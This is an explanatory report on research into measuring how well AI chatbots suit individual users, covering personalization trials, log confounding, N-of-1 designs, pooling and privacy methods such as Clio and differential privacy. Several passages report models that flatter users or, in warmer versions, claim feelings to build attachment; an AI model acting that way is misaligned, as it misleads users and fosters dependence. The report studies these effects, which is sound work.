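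In the platform's logs, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear increase with voice, and text conversations showed more emotional signs on some measures. They conclude that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice. The same kind of confounding makes a model look bad in the logs when a programmer prefers it for hard bugs.

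The weakest comparison is between the start and end of the month. Every participant used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain why people felt less lonely. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who left may have reacted differently.

Changes in individual users can also mislead. Participants who socialized least at the start tended to socialize more by the end, even though they also used the chatbot more and heavier use was associated with less socializing. Regression to the mean could explain this, because someone who first answers the survey after an unusually quiet week will probably report a more ordinary one later. A provider that tracked its loneliest users could see them improve for the same reason and wrongly credit the chatbot.

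### Five days of advice, with and without personalization

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, tested whether it helps if a model knows the user. The 992 participants talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The trial randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the model. The plain version kept nothing between sessions, the memory version received summaries of earlier sessions, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

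After each session, participants rated the model and the conversation. The table shows how much the ratings changed per session with the plain version, and how much faster or slower they changed with the other two versions. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the paper's standard errors and p-values.

| Measure | Plain version, change per session | Extra change with memory | Extra change with survey |
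|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model | +0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.04) |
| Usefulness | +0.14 (0.10 to 0.18) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | +0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| How intimate or deep the conversation felt | +0.11 (0.07 to 0.15) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| Willingness to act on the advice | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) | +0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | +0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) |

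All four measures rose even when the model forgot everything overnight. If a provider had switched on memory for everyone on Monday and compared closeness on Monday and Friday, it would have seen a rise of about 0.72 points (four steps of 0.18) and might have credited memory. But closeness rose by 0.60 points over the same period in the version without memory. The difference of 0.12 points has an interval from −0.12 to 0.36, so memory may have contributed nothing.

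The researchers attribute the rise to repeated exposure. People may have learned how to get better answers or become used to the model. The order of the topics could also have contributed. If everyone took them in the order the paper lists, the week began with the ideals of a healthy relationship and ended with planning a difficult conversation, which is a more practical task. A provider's logs have a similar problem, because users change what they ask for as they gain experience.

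Ratings and behaviour can also diverge. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports on people who used a companion program called PAIR for 14 days. Their messages became about 4.3% shorter each day, which would make them 43% shorter by the last day. But they kept using the program about as often and rated it slightly more helpful in the second week, so they may have learned how little they needed to write rather than lost interest.

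### Disclosure, reliance and asking for advice

Participants in the DeepMind trial noticed the personalization. On a combined measure of how personalized the model seemed, the memory version scored 0.80 points above the plain version (0.62 to 0.98) and the survey version scored 0.94 points above it (0.76 to 1.12). Yet neither group felt closer to the model on average, with differences from the plain version of 0.03 points for memory (−0.23 to 0.28) and 0.06 for survey (−0.20 to 0.32).

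Judging from the transcripts, memory does seem to have encouraged people to share more. An automatic count of personal details, opinions and feelings rose by 0.16 per session with the plain version (0.11 to 0.21), and by a further 0.10 per session with memory (0.02 to 0.17). People in the memory group didn't report deeper conversations than the others, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in average counts between the memory and plain versions narrowly missed significance after correction.

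To test reliance, the researchers asked people to list uses for a paperclip and offered them AI suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible. Compared with the plain group, people in the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions (−0.27 to 0.51), and those in the survey group accepted 0.17 more (−0.22 to 0.56). The trial found no clear increase in over-reliance. But the task is a weak guide to reliance on personal advice, because someone who accepts an impossible use for a paperclip might still question bad advice about their own life.

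The difference was clearer on the first day, when people were less willing to follow advice from the memory version (by 0.34 points, 0.12 to 0.56) and the survey version (by 0.39, 0.15 to 0.63) than from the plain one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the memory group's reaction, because its model had nothing to remember on the first day. As the researchers note, both personalized versions had different instructions from the plain one, so the wording may have caused the difference.

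Personalization didn't detectably change how comfortable people were asking a chatbot for advice. Compared with the plain group, the difference was −0.08 points for the memory group (−0.26 to 0.10) and −0.07 for the survey group (−0.25 to 0.11). After adjusting for their answers before the study, people in the plain group ended the week 0.62 points more comfortable asking the chatbot than a friend (0.46 to 0.78). The survey version narrowed the gap in comfort between the chatbot and a human expert by 0.30 points (0.08 to 0.52). It may also have narrowed the gap with friends by 0.25 points (0.03 to 0.47), but that result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

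The paper also reports that people in the plain and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. That would be a serious harm if chatbot use caused it, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Five days may be too short to see how people's feelings about a model develop. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmer versions tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by claiming to have feelings and experiences of their own.

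In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A one-day test would have exaggerated the long-term appeal of warmth. A four-week test would still have favoured the warm versions, though people found them no more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, −1.9 to 2.3).

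Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each Friday, participants said how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. On average, sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and the gap widened over the month. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so the end of the study probably contributed. The warm versions also increased people's stated interest in seeking AI companionship in the future by 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5).

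None of this measurably improved health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions (−0.05 to 0.05), and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People randomly assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations, 0.01 to 0.11), although they had liked their conversations more at first. Half of the participants had a version with memory of earlier chats, but the memory had no detectable effect on their health or on how much they liked the AI.

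A separate group of 1,506 people used the model once and answered more questions a month later. The four-week participants had about twice this group's odds of choosing to say goodbye to the model at the end (odds ratio 2.02, 1.74 to 2.33). People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence about repeated exposure than the comparisons between versions.

### Choosing between kinds of personalization

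In the trials so far, each person used only one version. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) let people compare several. It invited back 530 people who had rated AI answers in 2023. In one session of about 52 minutes, each person talked to four models on four topics without knowing which model was which. All four models were based on Meta's Llama. One was the generic model, and the other three used the 2023 data in different ways.

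| Model | Rating compared with the generic model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) |
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to this person's | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) |
| Given a written description of the person | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) |

Three quarters of the gain from the adapted model came from learning what people in general like. Tailoring it to each person added only 1.46 points. The written descriptions did badly largely because they led to shorter answers, and the researchers think they would work better with stronger models. Both trained models were more sycophantic than the others, and people rated sycophantic answers higher, so part of these models' advantage may come from answers that people liked but that didn't help them.

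The gain from tailoring was small, but this doesn't seem to be because people changed their minds. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences.

The study also shows how hard it is to infer a person's favourite model from their behaviour. The model people wrote to first, or most, was the one they said they liked best only about 30% to 39% of the time. Random guessing among the four models would be right 25% of the time. Even people's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations gave the same favourite in only 68.8% of cases. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a person's profile and all four transcripts, it picked that person's favourite 40% of the time.

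### From group averages to one person

Individual participants differed widely from these averages. In the DeepMind trial, closeness rose by an average of 0.15 points per session, but individual trends had a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those trends follow a bell curve, about a third of participants felt less close to the model as the week went on.

Five ratings aren't enough to tell which participants those were. The paper's figures imply that one person's ratings typically differ from their trend by about 0.8 points, so the margin of error on that trend is about ±0.5 points per session. Even an exact trend would not show how well the model suited the person, because they never tried another version.

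The four-week trial sorted people by their individual trends. In 23% of participants, sadness at the end of the week rose while their liking for the model fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Given their odds ratio, that implies a rise from about 21% with a cold version to 25% with a warm one. If warmth caused the pattern in some people and prevented it in nobody, more than four in five of those who showed it with a warm version would also have shown it with a cold one. Finding the pattern in one user's record is therefore poor evidence that the model's warmth caused it.

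A provider can normally see when users give up on a model, but paying people to finish a trial removes that signal. Participants in the MIT trial received $100 for completing it, and those in the DeepMind trial received $20 an hour plus a bonus for finishing. Someone who would otherwise have given up after two days had a reason to stay, so their dislike of the model could show in their ratings but not in their attendance.

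The researchers also chose most of the topics, but how well a model serves a particular user depends on the tasks that user brings. Someone who wants help with an email, a spreadsheet and a rash can learn little from how strangers felt after five days of advice about relationships. None of the trials lasted longer than about a month, so they could not show whether a user would be glad of the help a year later.

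*PRISM-X* comes closest to measuring fit because each person tried every model, but four topics provide very little data about anyone. After seeing one answer from each model, participants chose the adapted model 31.8% of the time, more often than any other. If everyone had that chance of choosing it on each topic, 22% of people would not choose it on any of the four (0.682⁴). A provider that looked only at those four choices would conclude that the adapted model did not suit these people.

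## Stanford's method for comparing models when users choose their own

In the trials above, researchers decided which model each person used. Outside trials, people often choose for themselves, and their choices can make the worse model look better. Suppose a user splits 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones between two models. Model B is better at both kinds, but the user usually sends the easy ones to model A.

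| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Satisfied with B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

A appears to be 15 points ahead only because it gets more of the easy tasks. If a coin flip had determined which model got each task, each would have received about 50 of each kind, and B would have led 77.5% to 70%.

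An analyst who knew which tasks were hard could compare models on tasks of similar difficulty. But logs often don't record why a user picked a model. The reason might be a deadline or how well the user knows the subject, and it may also affect how they judge the answer. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) propose a way to compare models despite this hidden confounding.

### A log, an experiment and a replay

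The method uses three sources of data. The first is a large log in which users chose their own models. The second is a small experiment in which the provider picks the model at random and records how well the answer did. The third is a replay, in which the provider gives stored prompts to any model and collects the answers. Replay needs no users and shows what a model would have written, while the experiment shows how well people receive such answers.

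| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | The context, meaning everything the model receives | A request to summarize a news article |
| U | The user's state, which the log doesn't record | The reader is in a hurry |
| A | The model | One that writes tersely |
| M | The answer | A two-sentence summary |
| Y | The outcome, from 0 to 1 | How well the summary served the reader |

Confounding arises because U affects both A and Y. A reader in a hurry is more likely both to choose the terse model and to be pleased with a short summary.

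The experiment provides a scoring rule, r∗(x, m), which is the average outcome when people who send request x receive answer m. The value of model a for request x is then

q(x, a) = E[r∗(x, M)]

where M is an answer that model a writes when the provider replays x. In words, the provider has the model answer the stored request several times, scores each answer by how people in the experiment received answers like it, and averages the scores. For example, if the model writes a short summary 70% of the time, with a score of 0.9, and a long one 30% of the time, with a score of 0.5, its value for that request is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Averaging q over all requests gives the model's overall value, μ(a).

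### Four steps of the proof

The provider wants to know the average outcome if everyone who sent request x had to use model a, whichever model they would have chosen. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the formula gives this average if five assumptions hold.

1. The scoring rule is fair. In the experiment, chance picks the model, so readers in a hurry are no more likely than others to get the terse one (assumption A1). The model sees only the request, so the reader's hidden state can't affect the answer in any other way (A4). The people who receive a given answer are therefore a fair sample of everyone who sends that request.
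2. The scores also apply outside the experiment. The same person in the same state must react to the same answer in the same way, whether or not they are in the experiment (A3). This would fail if people were more forgiving because they knew they were taking part in a trial.
3. Replay supplies the right answers to score. The replayed model must write each possible answer as often as the live model would, and the experiment must have covered answers of that kind (A2). Averaging their scores then gives q.
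4. Averaging q over requests gives μ. This requires the requests in the experiment to be typical of those the provider cares about (A5). If they aren't, q can still be right for the requests that the experiment covered.

The first step fails in an ordinary log. Suppose half of all readers are in a hurry and rate a terse model's summaries 0.9, while the rest rate them 0.3. The model's fair score, the average over all readers, is 0.6. But if 90% of the people who choose the model are in a hurry, the average in the log is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. More log data of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in this wrong score without correcting it.

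The proof doesn't use the log. With a big enough experiment, the provider wouldn't need replay either, because it could average the outcomes for each request and model directly. Replay makes a small experiment more informative, since a person's reaction to one model's answer also helps score a similar answer from another model.

### When the log helped

The log can still make the estimates more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods, which ranged from ignoring the log to relying on it completely. An existing method called cross-validated causal inference did best overall in their summarization test. It fits one model to both the log and the experiment, and sets the log's weight by checking predictions against experimental outcomes left out of the fitting.

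The summarization test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarizing systems. A language model scored one stored summary of each article from each system for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers invented four types of user, each giving these qualities different weights, and created the log and the experiment by sampling from this collection. Each method recommended a system for each new article. A method's regret is how far the recommended system's summary fell short of the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1.

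| Experimental outcomes | Log entries | Regret, experiment only | Regret, log only | Regret, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

Using the log helped when the experiment had only 20 outcomes. With 200, using the experiment alone worked slightly better. But these figures are noisy. The two results with 20 outcomes in the experiment-only column (0.0170 and 0.0140) can differ only by chance, because that method never uses the log, and the gap between them is about as large as the advantage from using the log.

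Using the log alone worked surprisingly well, which suggests that the confounding in this test was too mild to affect the results much. When the researchers changed the scoring so that only excellent summaries earned much credit, every method did worse. The experiment alone then had the lowest average regret of the four methods reported (0.0376, compared with 0.0423 for the combined method).

The coding test used real software bugs and stored attempts by AI agents to fix them. How useful the log was depended on what counted as a good result. One method used the log only to learn a compact description of each fix, based on features such as its size and how closely it kept to the problem. It then used the experiment to learn how those features affected the outcome. When the outcome depended only on such features, this method's regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the better of two methods that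 learned from the log's outcomes. When the outcome depended mainly on whether the fix worked, this method's regret was 0.0415 higher. A small, tidy fix may still not work, so a description based on tidiness leaves out whether the fix works, which matters most to the user.

Neither test involved real users choosing between models. Jin and Syrgkanis say a live randomized trial should still confirm any decision about which model to deploy.

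### From a request to a person

The method estimates a model's average value for a request across the people who might send it, so it can miss how well the model serves a particular person. Suppose one model writes a terse summary and another writes a detailed one. Readers in a hurry rate the terse summary 0.9 and the detailed one 0.3, while everyone else does the reverse. If each group makes up half of the readers, both models have a value of 0.6 for this request. The method would correctly report a tie, although every reader has a strong reason to prefer one of the models.

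A provider could include the user's history in X. But the scoring rule would then need experimental outcomes from people with similar histories, and if X identified the user, the rule would need outcomes from that user.

Memory causes a different problem because Assumption A4 requires the stored context to contain everything about the user that affects the answer. If ChatGPT has saved notes about a user and the provider replays the prompt without them, the new answer may differ from the one the user would have received. Saving the notes with each prompt would fix this. Longer conversations are harder to replay. The user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later said it should be vegan might never have needed the second message if another model's first reply had included a question about diet. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit their results to single exchanges.

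The method also compares models only on the outcome that the provider records. If Y is a thumbs-up, the method can remove the bias caused by users choosing their own model, but a flattering model will still score well.

### Switching one person between models

The direct way to measure fit is within-user randomization. Before each conversation, the provider randomly chooses model A or B without telling the user which, and records the outcome. Over many conversations, each model gets a similar share of the user's hard tasks, bad moods and deadlines. METR did something similar in its trials by randomly deciding whether a developer could use AI on each task.

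Medical researchers call such a study an N-of-1 trial because it has one participant. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) describes these trials as the gold standard for finding out what works for an individual. An N-of-1 trial averages over one person's treatment periods, whereas an ordinary trial averages over people, as Daza (2026) explains in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*.

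The difficulty is getting enough data. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of conversations that satisfy the user with each model. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed with each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 70% to 80%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 conversations per model and 580 in total. Google's developers averaged 17 conversations in nine weeks, and at that rate 580 would take almost six years.

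| Rise in satisfaction | Conversations per model | Time at 17 conversations in nine weeks | Time at ten conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | about 1,250 | 25 years | 8 months |
| 70% to 80% | about 290 | almost 6 years | 2 months |
| 70% to 90% | about 60 | 14 months | 12 days |

These times assume that the user reports an outcome for every conversation, which few people do. For most people, then, the trial can detect only very large differences before the provider replaces both models. If B is better by 10 points, using A for 290 conversations will also cause about 29 more failures than using B would have.

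### Partial pooling

An analyst can learn more from a short trial by combining the user's results with other people's. Suppose that, across many users' trials, people are satisfied 3 percentage points more often with B than with A on average, and the true difference varies between users with a standard deviation of 5 points. One user has had 50 conversations with each model and was satisfied 15 points more often with B.

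Taken alone, that 15 is very uncertain. With satisfaction around 70%, its standard error is about 9.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +33. It is also unusually high, since few users in this population have a true difference anywhere near 15 points. Partial pooling moves the estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the user's own data are less reliable. The weight on the user's own result is

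w = 5² / (5² + 9.2²) = 0.23

and the pooled estimate is

3 + 0.23 × (15 − 3) ≈ 5.7 points

with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the true differences follow a bell curve, there is about a 90% chance that B is better for this user. But the chance was already 73% before the user had a single conversation, because B is better for most people. The 100 conversations therefore added only a modest amount of information.

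With 290 conversations per model, the standard error would fall to 3.8 points and the weight would rise to 0.63. The same +15 result would then give a pooled estimate of 10.6.

Gârbacea and colleagues ranked models for each user without pooling, which exaggerates the differences between people. In the example above, the true differences between users have a standard deviation of 5 points, but noise would raise the standard deviation of the separate estimates to about 10.4, making users appear to differ about twice as much as they do.

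Pooling can be inaccurate for unusual users. If a user's true gain from B is 15 points, the pooled estimate will be too low until there is a lot of data. Comparing the user with people who do similar work would help, because their average difference should be closer to the user's own. The estimate also depends on knowing how much users vary, which requires trials with many people.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used a form of pooling to estimate how much users would gain from having a model chosen for them. They analysed about 115,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, which picks the two models in each comparison at random, so users' own choice of model could not bias the results. They used these votes to estimate how much people's tastes vary in things like length, tables and accuracy. They then simulated users with those tastes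 and gave each of them one of ten models.

For 53% of the simulated users, the best model differed from the one that was best for the average user, but the gain from switching was small. When the researchers knew a user's tastes exactly, the user preferred the chosen model's answer to that of the model best for the average user 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no gain. This fell to 53% when they had to learn the tastes from 40 of the user's choices, and to 51% with ten choices. Forty choices can reveal something useful because choosing a short answer gives evidence about every model that writes short answers.

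Even these gains depend on users' tastes lasting. The researchers could not distinguish a person who always likes tables from one who only wanted one that day, and their simulation assumes that all such differences are permanent. Their model also measures approval, so it treats a link as attractive whether or not it works, and it estimates that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy as judged by a language model.

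Telling a model what the user likes may work better than switching models. When Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro written instructions based on a simulated user's known tastes, the user was predicted to prefer the resulting answer to the model's ordinary one 68% of the time. Links accounted for much of this gain. A provider that finds a poor fit should therefore check whether an instruction such as "keep it short" would fix it before moving the user to another model.

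### Carry-over and changing tasks

Switching between models works best when one conversation doesn't affect the next. In medicine, researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout, so that the first can wear off. Daza describes a study of sleep and blood sugar that lasted eight periods of three days each. In some periods, the participant slept no more than four hours on the first night and then had two nights to recover. In the others, they slept at least six hours every night. The first analysis suggested that lost sleep raised blood sugar (p = 0.023), but the researchers found no clear effect after adjusting for other influences (p = 0.66). With so few periods, the result can easily change with the analysis.

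A washout can't remove what a user has learned from a model. Suppose B's explanations raise satisfaction by 10 points in the current conversation and by another 5 in the next one, whichever model the user gets. If a coin flip picks the model each time, half of A's conversations and half of B's will follow a conversation with B, so B's teaching raises both models' scores equally. The trial will correctly measure a 10-point difference within conversations, but a user who always had B would be 15 points more satisfied than one who always had A.

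Switching models once a week instead of before every conversation would capture most of the lasting benefit. But conversations in the same week tend to be alike, since a bad week at work affects all of them. With ten conversations a week and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the number of conversations needed per model from 290 to about 550.

Memory can carry over too. If both models use the same saved notes, B can benefit from what the user told A. Separate notes would prevent this, but each model would then collect information about the user only half as fast as in normal use.

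Giving the user A for the first half of the trial and B for the second would be much worse. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's ratings rose over five days even with a model that remembered nothing, which would favour whichever model came second. Over longer periods, people may become more demanding. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Among voters they could follow for at least a month, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. At that rate, a user who had A for six months and then B for six months would reject B's answers about 11 points more often even if the models were equally good.

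People's choices between two answers were steadier. In 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Chen and colleagues identified voters by internet address, so they may have counted several people as one voter. Still, the results are a good reason to alternate the models throughout a trial, so that any change in standards affects both equally.

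A user's tasks can change during a trial even if the models alternate. Suppose B is 10 points better than A for spreadsheets and 10 points worse for emails. For someone whose work is 80% spreadsheets and 20% emails, B is 6 points better overall. If they change jobs halfway through the trial and those proportions reverse, B becomes 6 points worse. The trial would show no difference on average, which is wrong for both jobs. An analyst who separated the two kinds of task could find the right answer for each, but would need enough conversations of each kind.

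### Testing whether personalization is worth it

Before running long trials on individual users, a provider could estimate how much users would gain from having a model chosen for each of them. In the pooling example, B is better by 3 points on average, and A is better for about 27% of users. If the provider gave A to exactly those users, each would gain about 3 points, but average satisfaction across all users would be only 0.8 points higher than if everyone had B. If the provider had to choose based on 50 conversations per model from each user, it would make many mistakes, and the average gain would be about 0.1 points.

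Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, describe a test for whether such a gain exists. It estimates

ψ = average outcome under the best personalized rule − average outcome if everyone gets the single best option

and checks whether ψ is greater than zero. It isn't enough for people to respond differently. If B helps some users by 2 points more than A and others by 10 points more, everyone should still have B, and ψ is zero.

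Using the same data to find the best rule and to measure its gain usually overstates the gain, because the rule fits chance patterns in the data. The test avoids this by dividing the data into six parts. It uses three to learn the personalized rule and the single best option, two to predict outcomes, and one to measure the gain. It then rotates the parts until each has been used to measure the gain, and repeats the procedure with many random divisions.

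The researchers tried the test on four datasets, none of which involved language models. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the paper's estimates and standard errors.

| Dataset | People | Estimated gain from personalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Job training or none, chosen by age | 10,214 | $10.10 a week in wages ($4.70 to $15.50) |
| Drug, psychotherapy or both for depression | 647 | No significant gain |
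| Prompts to help people finish online courses | 199,517 | 0.18 percentage points in completion (−0.33 to 0.69) |
| Which of ten jokes to recommend | 48,447 | 0.13 points out of 5 (0.09 to 0.17) |

The job-training gain is partly artificial because the researchers changed the wages of participants aged 18 and 19 so that personalization would help. The result shows that the test can detect a benefit when one exists, but it doesn't show that job training should depend on age. The depression data show why repeating the random splits matters. A simpler method that splits the data once reported a significant benefit in 8% of random splits, although neither the new test nor earlier research found one.

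The joke data most resemble a provider's records, because the rule could use each person's ratings of 90 other jokes. Even with that much history, and with humour varying so much between people, the gain over giving everyone the most popular joke was small.

A provider could apply the test to a randomized comparison of two models, using what it knows about each user. The provider could not simply use ordinary logs, because the test assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both which option people get and how well they do. If the test found no benefit, that result would apply only to the rules tried. A rule based on a user's past conversations might help even if one based on age and language did not.

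The test's guarantee against false alarms also requires one option to be best on average. Li and Brunskill note that this excludes a treatment that helps women exactly as much as it harms men. For AI models, it excludes an exact tie in which each model satisfies the people the other fails. The guarantee therefore would not apply in the case where choosing the right model for each person matters most.

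## Privacy: what providers may learn about one user

Measuring how well a model serves one user requires records of that person over time, often hundreds of conversations. A dozen emails were enough to reveal Ruth's dislike of long drafts, but only because her provider could tell that all twelve were hers. Providers often protect privacy by removing the information that connects a user's conversations. If Ruth's twelve emails were mixed with 12,000 from other people, her five requests for cuts would barely change the average, and nobody could tell that they came from one person.

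### Clio and the smallest group it reports

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. The tool would process Ruth's email to her tenants about the water as follows.

1. A language model describes the conversation in a few words, leaving out private information. Ruth's might become "write a notice to tenants about a water shutoff". Clio also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
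2. Clio converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups nearby descriptions into clusters. Ruth's email joins other landlords' messages.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few.
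4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again leaving out private information.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Clio then arranges the rest in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

Anthropic defines private information broadly. It includes details that would identify a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people.

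Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's output for 5,000 conversations and found no cluster with private information. Those conversations make at most 100 clusters of 50, so the result is encouraging but compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3% of clusters. The researchers say formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection.

An analyst can use Clio to find out how common landlords' emails are, or how many turns those conversations usually take, but not whether Ruth shortens only long drafts. Clio treats each conversation separately and reports only on groups. It also leaves out needs that few users share. If Ruth were one of five people using Claude to write to tenants in a rare language, Clio would drop their cluster, however badly the model served them.

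Anthropic chose this limit. To count the accounts in a cluster, Clio must link each conversation to an account, and Anthropic has used Clio's findings to ban a network of spam accounts. Analysing one person's conversations would also cost little. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so 200 conversations would cost about 10 cents at that rate.

### What single conversations hide

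Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study ratings of Claude and found higher approval in riskier conversations. They explain that privacy rules also limited them to single chat transcripts. The user who asked in January to be told when they were being unfair to their sister might describe the March quarrel in a new chat. An analyst who reads only that chat can't see the January request, and so can't tell that a flattering answer went against it.

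Anthropic also keeps conversations longer if users have rated them, for up to five years under the terms it introduced in 2025. The records it keeps longest therefore include only rated chats. Ana rates only the chats that fail, so hers would include none of the successful ones.

### Labels and a data clean room at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* used narrower output categories than Clio does. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A program called Privacy Filter removed identifying details, and language models then sorted the messages into fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers saw only the category labels. The most detailed scheme had 333 categories of work activity.

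A label such as "Personal Writing or Communication" would fit Ruth's email, but it wouldn't record the draft's length or her request to cut it. The study could show that people were using ChatGPT for more personal writing, but not whether a particular draft suited its reader.

The researchers also wanted to compare ChatGPT use with occupation and education for about 130,000 users. An outside company gathered the employment data from public sources and held it in a data clean room, a system that lets two parties analyse their data together without seeing each other's records. A committee of six co-authors, and then the data partner, had to approve each query. The partner allowed results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the data included 99 anaesthesiologists, the researchers would have had to suppress that group or merge it into a larger one, such as medical professionals.

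One sample included up to six messages from each of these users. Even if the researchers could have linked six messages to one person and two models, they would have learned little about which model served that person better. Suppose the person sent three messages to model A and three to model B, and was satisfied every time with B and never with A. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided in either direction would still arise by chance in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10% of the time.

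The study left out deleted conversations and people who had opted out of training. This respects users' choices, but it means the results may not hold for people who are careful about privacy.

### Differential privacy and the 73% limit

Removing names and setting minimum group sizes require someone to guess what might identify a person. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. The provider adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if that person's data had been different. The user-level version protects all of a person's conversations together. Protecting each conversation separately would be weaker, because a habit that runs through hundreds of them could still be visible in the result.

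Let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ only in one user's data. A publishing method M satisfies user-level differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. With ε = 1, changing one user's entire history can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely.

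Suppose a provider wants to publish which of two models, A or B, suits Ruth better. It can use randomized response, which means publishing the true answer with probability p and the false one otherwise. If the true answer is B, the provider publishes "B" with probability p. If Ruth's data had pointed to A, it would have published "B" with probability 1 − p. The limit therefore requires

p / (1 − p) ≤ e^ε, so p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

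With ε = 1, a method that is equally accurate for both answers can be right at most 2.718 / 3.718 of the time, or about 73%.

| ε | Highest chance that the published answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

A longer trial reduces the uncertainty about which model suits Ruth, but the provider must add the same noise after 5,800 conversations as after 58. Publishing a new answer every month requires more noise in each one, because every answer reveals a little more about her. To stay within a total of ε = 1 over five months, the provider could set ε = 0.2 for each answer, which would then be right only 55% of the time.

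An answer that is right 73% of the time may also add little to what people already know. In the pooling example, B was better for about 73% of users, so guessing "B" for Ruth would be right just as often. If the provider then published "A", A and B would be about equally likely to be better for her.

Differential privacy distorts averages much less. Suppose B suits 6,000 of 10,000 users better. Changing one person's data changes that count by at most one, so with ε = 1 the provider needs to add noise that typically shifts it by about one person. The provider can publish the 60% almost exactly while protecting every individual answer. Differential privacy therefore has little effect on the accuracy of an ordinary A/B test, but it prevents the provider from publishing a reliable judgment about one user.

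### Results that only the user sees

The 73% limit applies to what other people can learn. If the provider shows the result only to Ruth, nobody else receives anything, so the result needs no noise. One version of this idea, called joint differential privacy, allows each person's result to depend fully on their own data but requires that the results everyone else receives reveal almost nothing about that person.

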